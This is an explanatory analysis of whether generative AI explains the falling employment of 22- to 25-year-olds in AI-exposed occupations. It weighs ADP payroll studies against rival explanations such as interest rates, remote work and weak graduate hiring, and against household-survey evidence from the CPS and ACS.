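The 2026 analysis switched to the kept-pace shortfall because it needs no statistical model. The shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and this is the comparison to use for the trend. The measure still depends on choices, such as where to divide the quintiles. Unlike the earlier measure, it doesn't remove changes that affect whole firms, so a hiring freeze at firms with many exposed workers would increase the shortfall.

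The original within-firm estimate weakened. The table gives the results for ages 22 to 25 in log points. A p-value is the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true gap were zero.

| Data and sample | Most exposed quintile | Second most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| 2026 data, same rules for including firms | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
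| 2026 data, almost all usable firms | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

With the original rules, the estimate for the most exposed quintile has more than halved and is no longer statistically significant, even though the data now cover another eleven months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had improved how they match ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations, and both changes can move workers between quintiles.

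Reclassifying a worker matters more in a within-firm comparison because the groups are so small. The 2025 rules required a firm to have at least ten workers in the age group, an average of only about two per exposure quintile. Reclassifying one person can halve a group of two, while such errors mostly average out across several hundred thousand workers. The comparison also depends on firms that employ young people in both high- and low-exposure work, which excludes many small specialist firms.

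The newer estimates still point to a decline, but the within-firm gap for the most exposed quintile is only about a third of the overall gap. Much of the overall gap may therefore reflect differences in growth between firms rather than job cuts within them. The decline is also larger in the second most exposed quintile than in the most exposed, where AI should have had the greatest effect. This could be because β ranks different kinds of office work poorly.

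Comparing the falls in employment reported in different versions also requires care. Richardson's *Yes, AI is affecting employment. Here's the data* reported a 6% fall for exposed young workers up to July 2025, including falls of 20% for software developers and nearly 11% for customer service workers from their 2022 peaks. The 11% overall fall in the 2026 version reflects both another year of decline and the new method of filling in occupations.

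### ADP's role and the question of cause

Richardson is chief economist at ADP, which supplied the data to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, whose researchers wrote the study. ADP also supports the lab through a corporate membership program and sponsors an unrelated research project there. ADP Research collaborates on the lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the main results every month. ADP can review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information, but this right does not include a veto over the findings.

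The greater difficulty is that outsiders can't check the individual records, which ADP does not make public. The lab publishes results by occupation, and the economists share their code on request. Earlier versions of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues are available only by email. Even the Stanford team does not know which firms are in the data, so it can't check whether the firms that cut junior hiring are the ones that adopted AI.

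Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, call their results descriptive patterns rather than causal estimates. Some accounts of the study nevertheless treat AI as the established cause of the gap. Richardson's title does so, and a Fortune article, *It's not going away* (Lichtenberg, 2026), carried the summary "AI is eating entry-level work".

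Their wording has also become more cautious. In November 2025 they wrote that the results were consistent with AI having begun to "significantly" affect entry-level employment. In the 2026 version they drop that word and list the absence of widespread displacement first among their six facts. They give three main reasons for caution: exposed and less exposed occupations were already following different paths before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks by about half after controlling for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

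## Other explanations for the gap among young workers

Young workers in exposed occupations fell behind during a period of several other economic changes. Even without AI, any of these could have hurt young accountants and programmers more than young cooks and nurses. Offices closed in 2020, and much of their work stayed partly remote. Technology companies hired heavily and then stopped. In March 2022 the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest-rate increases in four decades.

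### Did the decline begin too early?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI is unlikely to explain a decline that began earlier. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) make this case in *Looking for the Ladder*, using 238 million US job advertisements. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They found that advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. They think this led to the later fall in employment because firms had stopped replacing people who left.

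They also doubt that firms could have acted on ChatGPT so quickly. Among software engineers and customer service workers, nearly half of the decline in young people's employment had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let other companies build ChatGPT's model into their software in March of that year, and first sold a version with security guarantees for businesses in August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

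Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found a similar timing in other data. They measured unemployment risk by dividing the number of people claiming unemployment insurance in each of 22 broad occupational groups by the group's employment, for every state and month from January 2015 to October 2025. The risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in highly exposed work than in unexposed work. This difference grew during the pandemic, began to shrink in early 2022, and had disappeared in some later quarters. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in exposed occupations leveled off instead of rising faster.

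Unemployment claims were unusually low in early 2022, so part of the rise was a return to normal. Claims also leave out most first-time job seekers, the group the dispute is mainly about, so Frank and colleagues examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes did at the same stage, and the shortfall began months before ChatGPT was released. These two classes also got fewer of the best-paid jobs, which suggests a broader problem for graduates.

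Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, the Stanford economists who conducted the payroll study, conceded part of the argument about timing in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. When they control for changes that affect a whole firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. A 2024 start fits the spread of AI among businesses much better than a 2022 start, but it depends on the within-firm estimate, which weakened when they revised the study in August.

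November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, may also be the wrong date to test. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article in the newsletter Forked Lightning, Harvard economist David Deming notes that only 5.4% of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024. He considers May 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, a much better starting point. So the early decline is poor evidence that AI was displacing workers in 2022, but the lack of a sharp break that November is little evidence about whether AI displaced workers in 2025 or 2026.

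### Why any hiring slowdown hits the youngest group

Workers soon age out of the 22–25 group, and few already have an office job when they enter it, so the number of office workers in the group depends heavily on new hires. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers stop all hiring for a year and lay nobody off, employment in the occupation falls by 25% at ages 22 to 25 and stays level in every older group.

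A partial slowdown in hiring has a similar effect. In the invented example below, an occupation has 1,000 workers in each of two age groups, and employers cut hiring by a fifth in both.

| | Ages 22–25 | Ages 35–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who leave their jobs in a year | 250 | 150 |
| Net loss from workers changing age group | 250 | 0 |
| Hires needed to keep employment level | 500 | 150 |
| Hires after the cut | 400 | 120 |
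| Change in employment | −10% | −3% |

Employment falls more than three times as much among young workers as in the other group, although the firms treated both groups alike. Workers age out of the young group at almost the same rate as before, which is enough to shrink it once hiring falls.

The age pattern is therefore weaker evidence for AI than it first appears. But aging can't explain why young workers in exposed occupations did worse than young workers in other jobs. That difference implies that hiring slowed more in exposed occupations, as the advertisements suggest it did. A general slowdown also doesn't fit easily with the payroll records, in which employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026, though this could partly be because fewer of them left their jobs.

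### The end of the pandemic boom

Firms that hired too many office workers in the pandemic might have needed fewer new ones later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined this using firms with payroll records since 2018. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 rose by about 13 percentage points in the most exposed quintile relative to the least exposed. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, which reversed the earlier rise and left it about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

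The gap had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022. If the decline had been only the end of a boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years.

This is a good reply to the simplest version of the argument, but the pace of the decline is a problem for both sides. The gap fell 13 points in the first 29 months or so, or 0.45 points a month, and 17 points in the next 43 months, or 0.40 points a month. It was falling about as fast before ChatGPT as afterwards, and extending the earlier trend would have predicted the whole later decline. There is some reason not to extend that trend, because the earlier fall was partly a recovery in less exposed jobs. Hiring fell less in exposed occupations in 2020, and employment in less exposed ones caught up as restaurants and shops reopened. But that recovery should have stopped narrowing the gap soon after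 it returned to its old level.

Earlier recessions also produced gaps of this size. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* compares young and older workers in exposed and other industries, and finds that young workers in exposed industries fell behind by about 15% in the 2001 recession and 18% in the 2008–2009 recession, compared with 16% recently. LLMs can't have caused either of the earlier gaps. But in both recessions, exposed industries lost older workers too. This time their employment of older workers has held steady or grown slightly, as we would expect if employers were protecting experienced staff or if AI were replacing only junior work.

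### Comparing similar occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested other explanations by adding controls. Controlling for remote work, for example, means comparing more and less exposed occupations with similar amounts of it. If remote work had caused the whole gap, little of the gap should then remain. The table gives the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles for ages 22 to 25, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the standard errors.

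| Control | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (±7.1) | −19.3 (±6.5) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (±8.0) | −17.4 (±7.4) |
| Remote work offered in job advertisements | −15.2 (±9.0) | −18.5 (±9.2) |
| Whether the work can be done from home | −17.3 (±7.8) | −17.1 (±7.3) |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 (±10.4) | −5.9 (±14.7) |
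| Interest rates, advertised remote work and graduate share together | −8.0 (±11.2) | −5.1 (±14.7) |

Of the controls, only the graduate share makes a large difference. However, a control is less reliable when it is measured poorly, and critics have reasons to doubt the measure of sensitivity to interest rates in particular.

### Higher interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet blame the Federal Reserve's rate increases, which began in the month when advertisements for exposed occupations peaked. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to finance growth. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. They add that advertisements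 for exposed occupations also fell more than others in early 2020, before generative AI could have been the reason.

The interest-rate control in the table comes from a 2020 study by Zens, Böck and Zörner, who estimated how employment in different occupations responds to changes in monetary policy. By their estimates, AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates, largely because construction and similar work is very sensitive and has little AI exposure. Controlling for this sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged. The gap also appears both among occupations with above-median sensitivity and among those with below-median sensitivity.

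But the estimates use rate changes from before 2020, mostly reflect goods-producing industries, and do not distinguish young workers from older ones. So they could easily miss how higher rates affected a software company's graduate hiring in 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study to support their own view, because it found that workers whose tasks are easy to automate are also more affected by monetary policy.

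Frank and colleagues reached the opposite result using unemployment claims. They allowed the effect of the Federal Reserve's interest rate on unemployment risk to vary with an occupation's AI exposure. Before this adjustment, exposed occupations seemed to have a large increase in risk after ChatGPT's release, but the extra increase was no longer statistically significant once the adjustment was made. A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore be misleading. However, the data cover only one large rise in interest rates, so anything else that affected office work from early 2022 onward could produce much the same pattern.

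Interest rates have since stabilized and fallen, while the payroll gap has kept growing. Economic Innovation Group's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* suggests that rates are probably still high enough to restrain the economy, so they may still be having an effect. However, Tucker's separate test with government records also suggests that interest rates play a limited role.

A tax change took effect at about the same time. From 2022, US firms had to spread deductions for research costs, including software developers' pay, over five years instead of taking them immediately. Frank and colleagues list the change as a possible cause but know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. The tax change can't explain most of the payroll gap, because the gap extends well beyond computer occupations and technology firms.

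### A weak market for graduates

The gap falls from about 18 points to 9 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates.

Graduate share may be a confounder, meaning it is related to AI exposure but affects employment for other reasons. For example, school closures during the pandemic might have left new graduates with weaker skills, or employers might need fewer graduates. Exposed occupations would then have lost young workers even without AI, and the estimate of 9 points would be closer to AI's contribution.

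Alternatively, education may be part of how AI affects employment. Employers might want fewer graduates because LLMs can reproduce much of the codified knowledge that college teaches. In that case, controlling for graduate share would remove some of the effect that economists want to measure, and 18 points would be the better estimate.

The payroll data can't separate the effect of AI exposure from that of education because the two overlap so much. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed quintile, so there are no low-exposure graduate professions to compare with accounting or law. The margin of error on the lower estimate also includes both zero and the original 18 points.

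The evidence is mixed on whether weak graduate hiring explains the gap. In occupations where more than 70% of workers are graduates, young people's employment has fallen overall, with only small differences by AI exposure. This fits a general weakness in graduate hiring, but the differences could also look small because β is poor at ranking different kinds of office work by exposure. In occupations with fewer than 30% graduates, employment has fallen in the most exposed jobs and grown in the least exposed, which a weak graduate market can't easily explain.

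Frank and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles with 3 million course syllabi to examine what graduates had studied. After ChatGPT's release, graduates who had studied the most AI-exposed skills found their first jobs slightly faster than other graduates, and earned slightly more if they entered highly exposed occupations. We would expect the opposite if AI had made their knowledge less valuable. However, the syllabi date from 2017 or earlier, and more capable students may have chosen these subjects. In the same analysis, the pay advantage of starting in a more exposed occupation shrank by about 70% after ChatGPT's release, as we would expect if AI were reducing demand for that work.

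### Remote work

Remote work has the most direct evidence among the rivals to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that it makes inexperienced staff less worth hiring. In simplified form, their model is

value of hiring a junior = current output − pay − cost of supervision + expected gain once the junior is experienced.

When junior and senior staff work in different places, supervision takes more of the senior staff's time and the juniors learn more slowly. Remote work therefore makes a junior less worthwhile to hire, even if the junior's output and pay are the same.

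Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. By the end of the period, the junior share of new hires was 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. They scored occupations by β and by the share of advertisements that offered remote work in 2021 and 2022. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. To separate the two effects, they estimated

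change in junior share = a + b₁ × remote-work exposure + b₂ × AI exposure.

The table shows the percentage-point change in the junior share of new hires from 2017–2019 to 2023–2025 for each standard deviation of exposure. "Alone" means the equation includes only one kind of exposure.

| Comparison | Remote work, alone | Remote work, with AI | AI, alone | AI, with remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
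| Occupations within states | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Occupational groups within firms | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 |

Including both remote work and AI in the estimation hardly changes the estimate for remote work but reduces the estimate for AI by more than two thirds. Lambert and Schindler also looked at firms that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022. These firms later reduced their shares of junior hires and of advertisements for people with little experience by about 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more than firms of similar exposure that had not advertised remote jobs.

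This comparison may favor remote work because the two measures differ in quality. The remote-work measure records what employers offered, while β is a 2023 judgment about what AI might do. Lambert and Schindler tested this problem in simulations by adding random errors to the AI scores. Even when the errors varied as much as the scores, AI's effect was wrongly attributed to remote work in fewer than 5% of runs. But β's errors may not be random. Remote work had the larger estimate in 21 of 24 comparisons using other measures, including one based on Claude use. There is still no equally broad record of which firms adopted AI, and Lambert and Schindler do not claim to rule out a strong effect of AI on employment.

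*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), a New York Fed article, supports the explanation with evidence from a Fortune 500 company. Software engineers there who sat near their colleagues received more feedback, especially if they were young. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After reopening, it resumed hiring them for teams that worked together but still preferred experienced people for teams spread across locations. An economy-wide hiring slump would not explain the difference between teams. Emanuel and colleagues estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. That rise was modest, from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025.

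In the payroll study, controlling for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work reduces the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Exposed young workers have also fallen behind in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work.

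They conclude that the disagreement comes from the data. LinkedIn profiles and payroll records cover different people, and the studies also define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler used a seniority rating based on job titles and work history, while the Stanford team used age. A 40-year-old who retrains as a bookkeeper might therefore count as junior only in Lambert and Schindler's study. It will be hard to tell which result to trust until someone applies both definitions to the same people.

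Deming thinks remote work made junior staff harder to train and forced firms to put office routines into shared documents, tickets and message threads, which then made the work easier to automate. Deming cites research by Gregor Schubert, which found that firms that adopted remote-work technology in the pandemic were more likely to invest in AI later. If Deming is right, remote work contributed to AI adoption, so controlling for remote work could hide some of AI's effect, as controlling for education might.

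### Low hiring and low firing

A general shortage of openings would also hurt young workers, even without any change in technology. The St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, in which firms pursue efficiency rather than expansion. They lay off few workers but also create few openings, and fewer workers change jobs, so people looking for a first job have little to apply for.

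Employers may also become choosier. In Forsythe's (2022) model of hiring, firms hire whoever applies when each vacancy attracts few applicants, because holding out for experience is expensive. When applicants are plentiful, firms can fill the same jobs with experienced people only. An entry-level position may therefore go to someone older, even if the work hasn't changed.

Between April 2023 and December 2025, the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than two percentage points, with no comparable decline at ages 25 to 64, according to CIO Dive, a technology news site reporting on the St. Louis Fed's research. Most of the fall showed up as higher unemployment rather than people leaving the labor force. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (Kassens and Rodgers, 2026) compared the contributions of job openings, demand for AI-related work and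 workers' own characteristics. The St. Louis Fed analysis attributes most of the deterioration to fewer openings and some of it to demand for AI-related work.

The same economists had already found, in December 2025, that fewer openings were raising unemployment among young adults both with and without degrees, which makes it less likely that the problem is confined to graduates. Under the low-hire explanation, young workers in general should struggle, but in the ADP sample their employment grew in less exposed occupations while it fell in more exposed ones. Fewer openings can explain that difference only if the openings disappeared mainly from exposed occupations, and something else must explain why they did.

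### Which explanations predict a gap still widening in mid-2026?

The kept-pace shortfall continued to grow, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a reason to favor lasting changes over temporary ones. But a single change in hiring can take years to have its full effect on an age group's employment. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people aged 22 every year and keeps them all until they turn 26, so it employs 400. If it permanently cuts hiring to 80 in 2022, employment falls to 380 after one year, then to 360, 340 and finally 320 in 2026, with no further change in hiring.

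The end of the pandemic boom fits the recent data worst, because the gap passed its pre-boom level in late 2022. Interest rates could explain continued widening only if hiring stayed low well after rates began to fall. A labor market with little hiring would keep employment among young workers weak while openings were scarce, but it would widen the gap between more and less exposed occupations only if openings remained scarcest in the more exposed ones.

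Remote work fits better because it has lasted. Deming estimates that 25% of US workdays were remote in May 2026, compared with 5% in 2019. If remote work permanently reduced junior hiring after 2022, the gap would have widened for several years, as in the example, but should soon level off. The effects of disrupted schooling could last longer, since someone who was 16 when schools closed in 2020 didn't turn 22 until 2026, and younger students have yet to enter the group.

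The gap should also widen if AI is the cause, and AI is the only one of these proposed causes that has been growing rapidly. If better models and wider use led directly to fewer junior jobs, the gap should now be widening faster. So far, its growth has instead slowed, from almost half a percentage point a month between November 2022 and July 2025 to slightly less than that over the following eleven months.

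## What household surveys show

Records from the payroll company ADP cover only people employed by its clients. Household surveys also reach people who work elsewhere, people looking for work and people who have given up looking, so economists can use them to check whether young workers are faring worse nationwide. But even a survey large enough to measure national unemployment includes few people of any particular age and occupation.

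### How precise the CPS is

The CPS sample has 60,000 eligible households, each taking part for eight months within a 16-month period. BLS chose the sample size to measure national and state unemployment. Its *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) sets the target that a monthly change of roughly 0.2 percentage points in the national rate should be statistically significant when unemployment is 6%.

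The survey has become less precise. In its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), BLS notes that the sample is the same size as in 1981, although the population has grown 61% since then. Over the last 15 years, the response rate has fallen from the low-90% range to the upper-60% range. One respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. A net change of fewer than 50 responses could move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points.

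Estimates for large groups are still fairly precise. For example, BLS's *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* reports an unemployment rate of 2.8% for people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.6% to 3.0%.

Now suppose that 2.1 million people aged 22 to 25 work in the most exposed quintile of occupations. The number of respondents who represent them is about

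2,100,000 / 3,500 = 600.

If we treat these people as independent random draws, the margin of error on their number is roughly

1.96 / √600 = 8%.

The estimate for a single month could therefore easily be anywhere from 1.93 to 2.27 million. For a change between two months with separate samples, the margin grows to about 11% (8% × √2). An 11% fall, like the one in the two most exposed quintiles of the ADP sample, would be hard to tell from chance. Comparing that change with the one in an equally large group of less exposed workers raises the margin to about 16 points. The corresponding gap in the payroll data is 19 points.

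Estimates for a single occupation are much less precise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the CPS includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month, which implies a margin of error between 28% and 41%. In their charts of young developers, customer service representatives and home health aides, estimated employment often rises or falls by 20% or more from one month to the next.

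Averaging over several months reduces sampling error, but the overlap in respondents from month to month limits the gain. If every month had a new sample, a three-month average would have a standard error 42% smaller than a single month's. In BLS's worked example for Black employment, it is only 14% smaller.

### Unemployment among exposed workers

Economists can get more precise estimates by including workers of all ages, as the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory did in March 2026. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest "observed exposure" with the 30% whose score was zero. They based this score partly on actual use of Claude. They chose unemployment as their main outcome because an unemployed person wants a job and hasn't found one. A fall in employment or job advertisements in one occupation is harder to interpret, since related occupations may be hiring more.

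Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has risen slightly more among the exposed workers, but the difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect a difference of about one percentage point. Their result rules out a collapse in office work, but the exposed group is a quarter of the US labor force, or about 43 million people, so about 400,000 more of them could be unemployed without the survey detecting it. For a group that normally has 3% unemployment, a one-point increase would be a rise of a third.

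Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), economists at the Economic Innovation Group, also used the CPS and found that unemployment had risen less in more exposed occupations. According to a Brookings review, they reached broadly the same conclusion with several exposure scores. This matters because scores often differ in which office jobs they rate as most exposed.

Using a different exposure score does not correct for people who have never worked in an exposed occupation. As Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed point out, if a computer science graduate never gets a programming job, the CPS would list her under her most recent occupation. If she last worked in a café, her unemployment raises the unemployment rate of a less exposed occupation.

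### Fewer young people starting exposed jobs

Because the CPS interviews the same households repeatedly, economists can also see when someone starts a job. Massenkoff and McCrory measured the share of 22- to 25-year-olds who reported a job they had not had the month before. The share starting work in occupations with no exposure has stayed at about 2% a month. The share starting work in the most exposed occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Its average since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022. They found no similar decline among workers over 25.

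The 14% fall is only barely statistically significant, and the number of people behind it is small. If the CPS follows 4,000 young people from one month to the next, a fall of half a percentage point means 20 fewer job starts. Job changes are also prone to error in surveys, since a respondent who describes the same job differently in two interviews may seem to have moved. (Early copies of the paper also had the labels for the two groups reversed in the chart of job starts, an error that Anthropic corrected on March 8, according to TechInformed.)

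To find where the decline comes from, Atkinson and Yamco divided occupations into thirds by β, compared workers aged 20 to 24 with those aged 25 to 55, and used 12-month averages to reduce noise. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the share of young people employed in the most exposed third fell from 16.4% to 15.5%, a proportional decline of about 5%. Employment in the other five groups rose or held roughly steady.

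They then checked three ways in which this could have happened:

- Layoffs would move young people from exposed jobs into unemployment. This flow did not increase.
- Unemployed people might take longer to find exposed jobs. Their job-finding rate fell, but it fell in all six groups.
- People entering the labor force might be less likely to go straight into an exposed job. For young entrants, this rate has fallen by more than three percentage points since its peak in November 2023. It held steady only for the least exposed jobs.

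The decline comes mainly from people who would previously have moved directly into an AI-exposed job from outside the labor force, often from college. Atkinson and Yamco compared the decline with past business cycles and concluded that it did not fit the typical cyclical pattern. They caution that something else related to AI exposure, such as education, could be responsible.

This agrees with the payroll records, where hiring fell and separations did not rise. It adds less support to Massenkoff and McCrory's result, because both studies use the same survey, the CPS. If it happened to include too few newly hired young office workers in 2024, both studies would show a decline that did not occur.

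Atkinson and Yamco calculate that the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points even if everyone missing from jobs exposed to AI had become unemployed.

### The graduates of summer 2026

New graduates should be the first to suffer if employers are cutting entry-level hiring. Fairlie and Wu studied people aged 22 to 25 who had left education, held a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and entered the labor market in June, July or August 2026. Those months may have been the first in which AI use at work was widespread enough to affect new graduates measurably.

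Unemployment among recent graduates is always nearly two percentage points higher in these three summer months than in the rest of the year. Comparing August with April would therefore show a surge every year, so Fairlie and Wu compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They also compared the change among recent graduates with the change in two other groups. The comparison with older graduates should remove the effect of anything that affects all graduates, and the comparison with young people without degrees should remove the effect of anything that affects all young people.

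Unemployment rose in June and then began to fall, as it usually does. It did not rise significantly more than in earlier summers or in either comparison group. Counting graduates who wanted work but were not yet searching, for example because they were moving house, did not change this result.

The result is good evidence against a sudden jump in graduate unemployment in 2026, but weaker evidence against a gradual rise. If employers began cutting junior hiring in 2024, the earlier summers would already include some of the effect. The sample is also small. If the group has about 4 million people, the CPS reaches roughly 1,100 of them a month, and the margin of error on a 7% unemployment rate is about 1.5 points.

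Fairlie and Wu also tested whether unemployment across occupations in 2026 was related to AI exposure or to the availability of remote work. They found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations where remote work was more available, which fits one of the main rival explanations for the payroll gap.

Over a longer period, the three years to early 2026, graduates' unemployment rate rose by 1.6 percentage points, according to SIEPR. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has also risen among young workers without degrees, who are much less likely to have AI-exposed jobs. The think tank takes this as a sign that AI is probably not causing the weak job market for young workers.

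That comparison is less convincing because graduates and people without degrees compete for work. A graduate who can't get an analyst's job may take a shop job that would otherwise have gone to someone without a degree. AI could then raise unemployment in both groups, and comparing them would hide the effect. The institute also notes that 85% of young graduates work in occupations with strong recent job growth. But that growth includes workers of every age, so it doesn't show that those occupations are still hiring beginners.

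The comparison between graduates and non-graduates can also suggest displacement that hasn't happened. InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* traces the trend mostly to young people without degrees leaving the labor force, and argues that its timing doesn't fit AI, which commentators have blamed. Suppose 90 of 100 young non-graduates have jobs and 10 are looking for work, a 10% unemployment rate. If five of the ten stop looking, the rate falls to 5.3%. Graduates' advantage then shrinks, although nobody has gained or lost a job.

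### Is the mix of occupations changing faster?

Another approach is to track the share of people in each occupation instead of unemployment rates. If AI is replacing certain kinds of work, the share of people in those occupations should shrink. The Budget Lab at Yale, a nonpartisan policy research center, has used the CPS to track these shares since ChatGPT's release.

Economists often summarize such changes with a dissimilarity index:

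change in the mix = ½ × sum over occupations of |share of workers now − share at the start|.

For example, if programmers fall from 4% to 3% of workers, nurses rise from 6% to 7% and nothing else changes, the index is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1%. One worker in a hundred would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix.

In October 2025, the Yale researchers reported that the mix of occupations had changed in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release much as it did after the arrival of the personal computer in the 1980s and the early internet in the 1990s (Axios, *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI*, 2025). They wrote in an article for Brookings that large-scale automation should have reduced employment in the occupations at greatest risk, but they found broad stability. An update in early 2026 again found that the picture "largely reflects stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide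 level" (Fortune, 2026).

Computers and the internet did eventually change which jobs people do, so a similar pace of change after three years means only that AI has not yet been unusually disruptive. The Brookings review found that the mix of jobs has changed faster since 2019 than in several earlier decades, though more slowly than in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, when workers were leaving agriculture. It found no acceleration after ChatGPT's release.

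The index is also poor at detecting job losses confined to young workers. The fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations removed only four or five of every 1,000 jobs in the ADP sample, which by itself would raise the index by less than half a percentage point. If firms gave the same work to people in their forties, the index would not change, because it counts workers by occupation, not age.

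### How employment and unemployment can disagree

Studies of payroll records mostly measure employment, while most of the CPS studies measure unemployment. Much of their apparent conflict comes from this difference. The invented figures below describe 1,000 people aged 22 to 25 from the whole population, before and after firms reduce entry-level hiring in exposed occupations.

| | Before | After |
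|---|---|---|
| Employed in exposed occupations | 400 | 350 |
| Employed in other occupations | 350 | 375 |
| Unemployed | 50 | 50 |
| Outside the labor force | 200 | 225 |
| Unemployment rate, whole group | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Unemployment rate, exposed occupations | 3.8% | 3.8% |

In this example, employment falls by 12.5% in exposed occupations and rises by 7.1% in the others, a gap of almost 20 points. Yet the group's unemployment rate rises by only 0.2 points, because half of the 50 people who would have had exposed jobs take other work and half leave the labor force. The unemployment rate for exposed occupations stays the same because it counts as unemployed only people who previously worked in one, and their number falls from 16 to 14, in line with employment. Even perfect unemployment data would therefore show almost none of the job loss.

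Massenkoff and McCrory reasonably put unemployment first because it more directly reflects immediate hardship, but an economist who relied on unemployment alone would miss most of the loss in this example.

The two measures can also diverge for purely statistical reasons. Each January, BLS updates the population estimates that determine how many people each CPS respondent represents. The January 2026 update reduced measured employment by 1.4 million and left the unemployment rate unchanged, as BLS explains in *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*. Measured employment fell because the new estimates included fewer people of the kinds likely to be working, not because people lost jobs. BLS has published adjusted figures back to 2020 for the main national totals but not for particular groups, so counts of young workers in exposed occupations have a break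 between December 2025 and January 2026.

### Payroll records against the American Community Survey

Household surveys and payroll records can conflict even when both measure employment. Economists can use the larger American Community Survey (ACS), like payroll records, to measure employment by age and occupation, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same calculation with both. For workers aged 22 to 25, they subtracted employment growth between 2022 and 2024 in the least exposed quintile of occupations from growth in the most exposed quintile.

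The gap was −2.2 percentage points in the ACS, with a 95% interval from −5.5 to +1.1, and −13.2 points in the ADP sample. (The more familiar figure of about −19 points covers the longer period to June 2026.) Sampling error in the ACS is too small to explain the difference between the ACS and ADP estimates.

The ADP sample includes only full-time employees, but restricting the ACS to similar workers changed its gap only slightly, to −1.9 points. The table shows this restricted comparison by sector.

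| Sector | ACS gap, points (95% interval) | ADP gap, points |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) | −23.1 |
| Goods-producing | +5.7 (−2.3 to +13.6) | −3.7 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | −4.9 (−14.2 to +4.3) | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | −1.5 (−14.1 to +11.1) | −8.0 |
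| All sectors | −1.9 (−5.9 to +2.0) | −13.2 |

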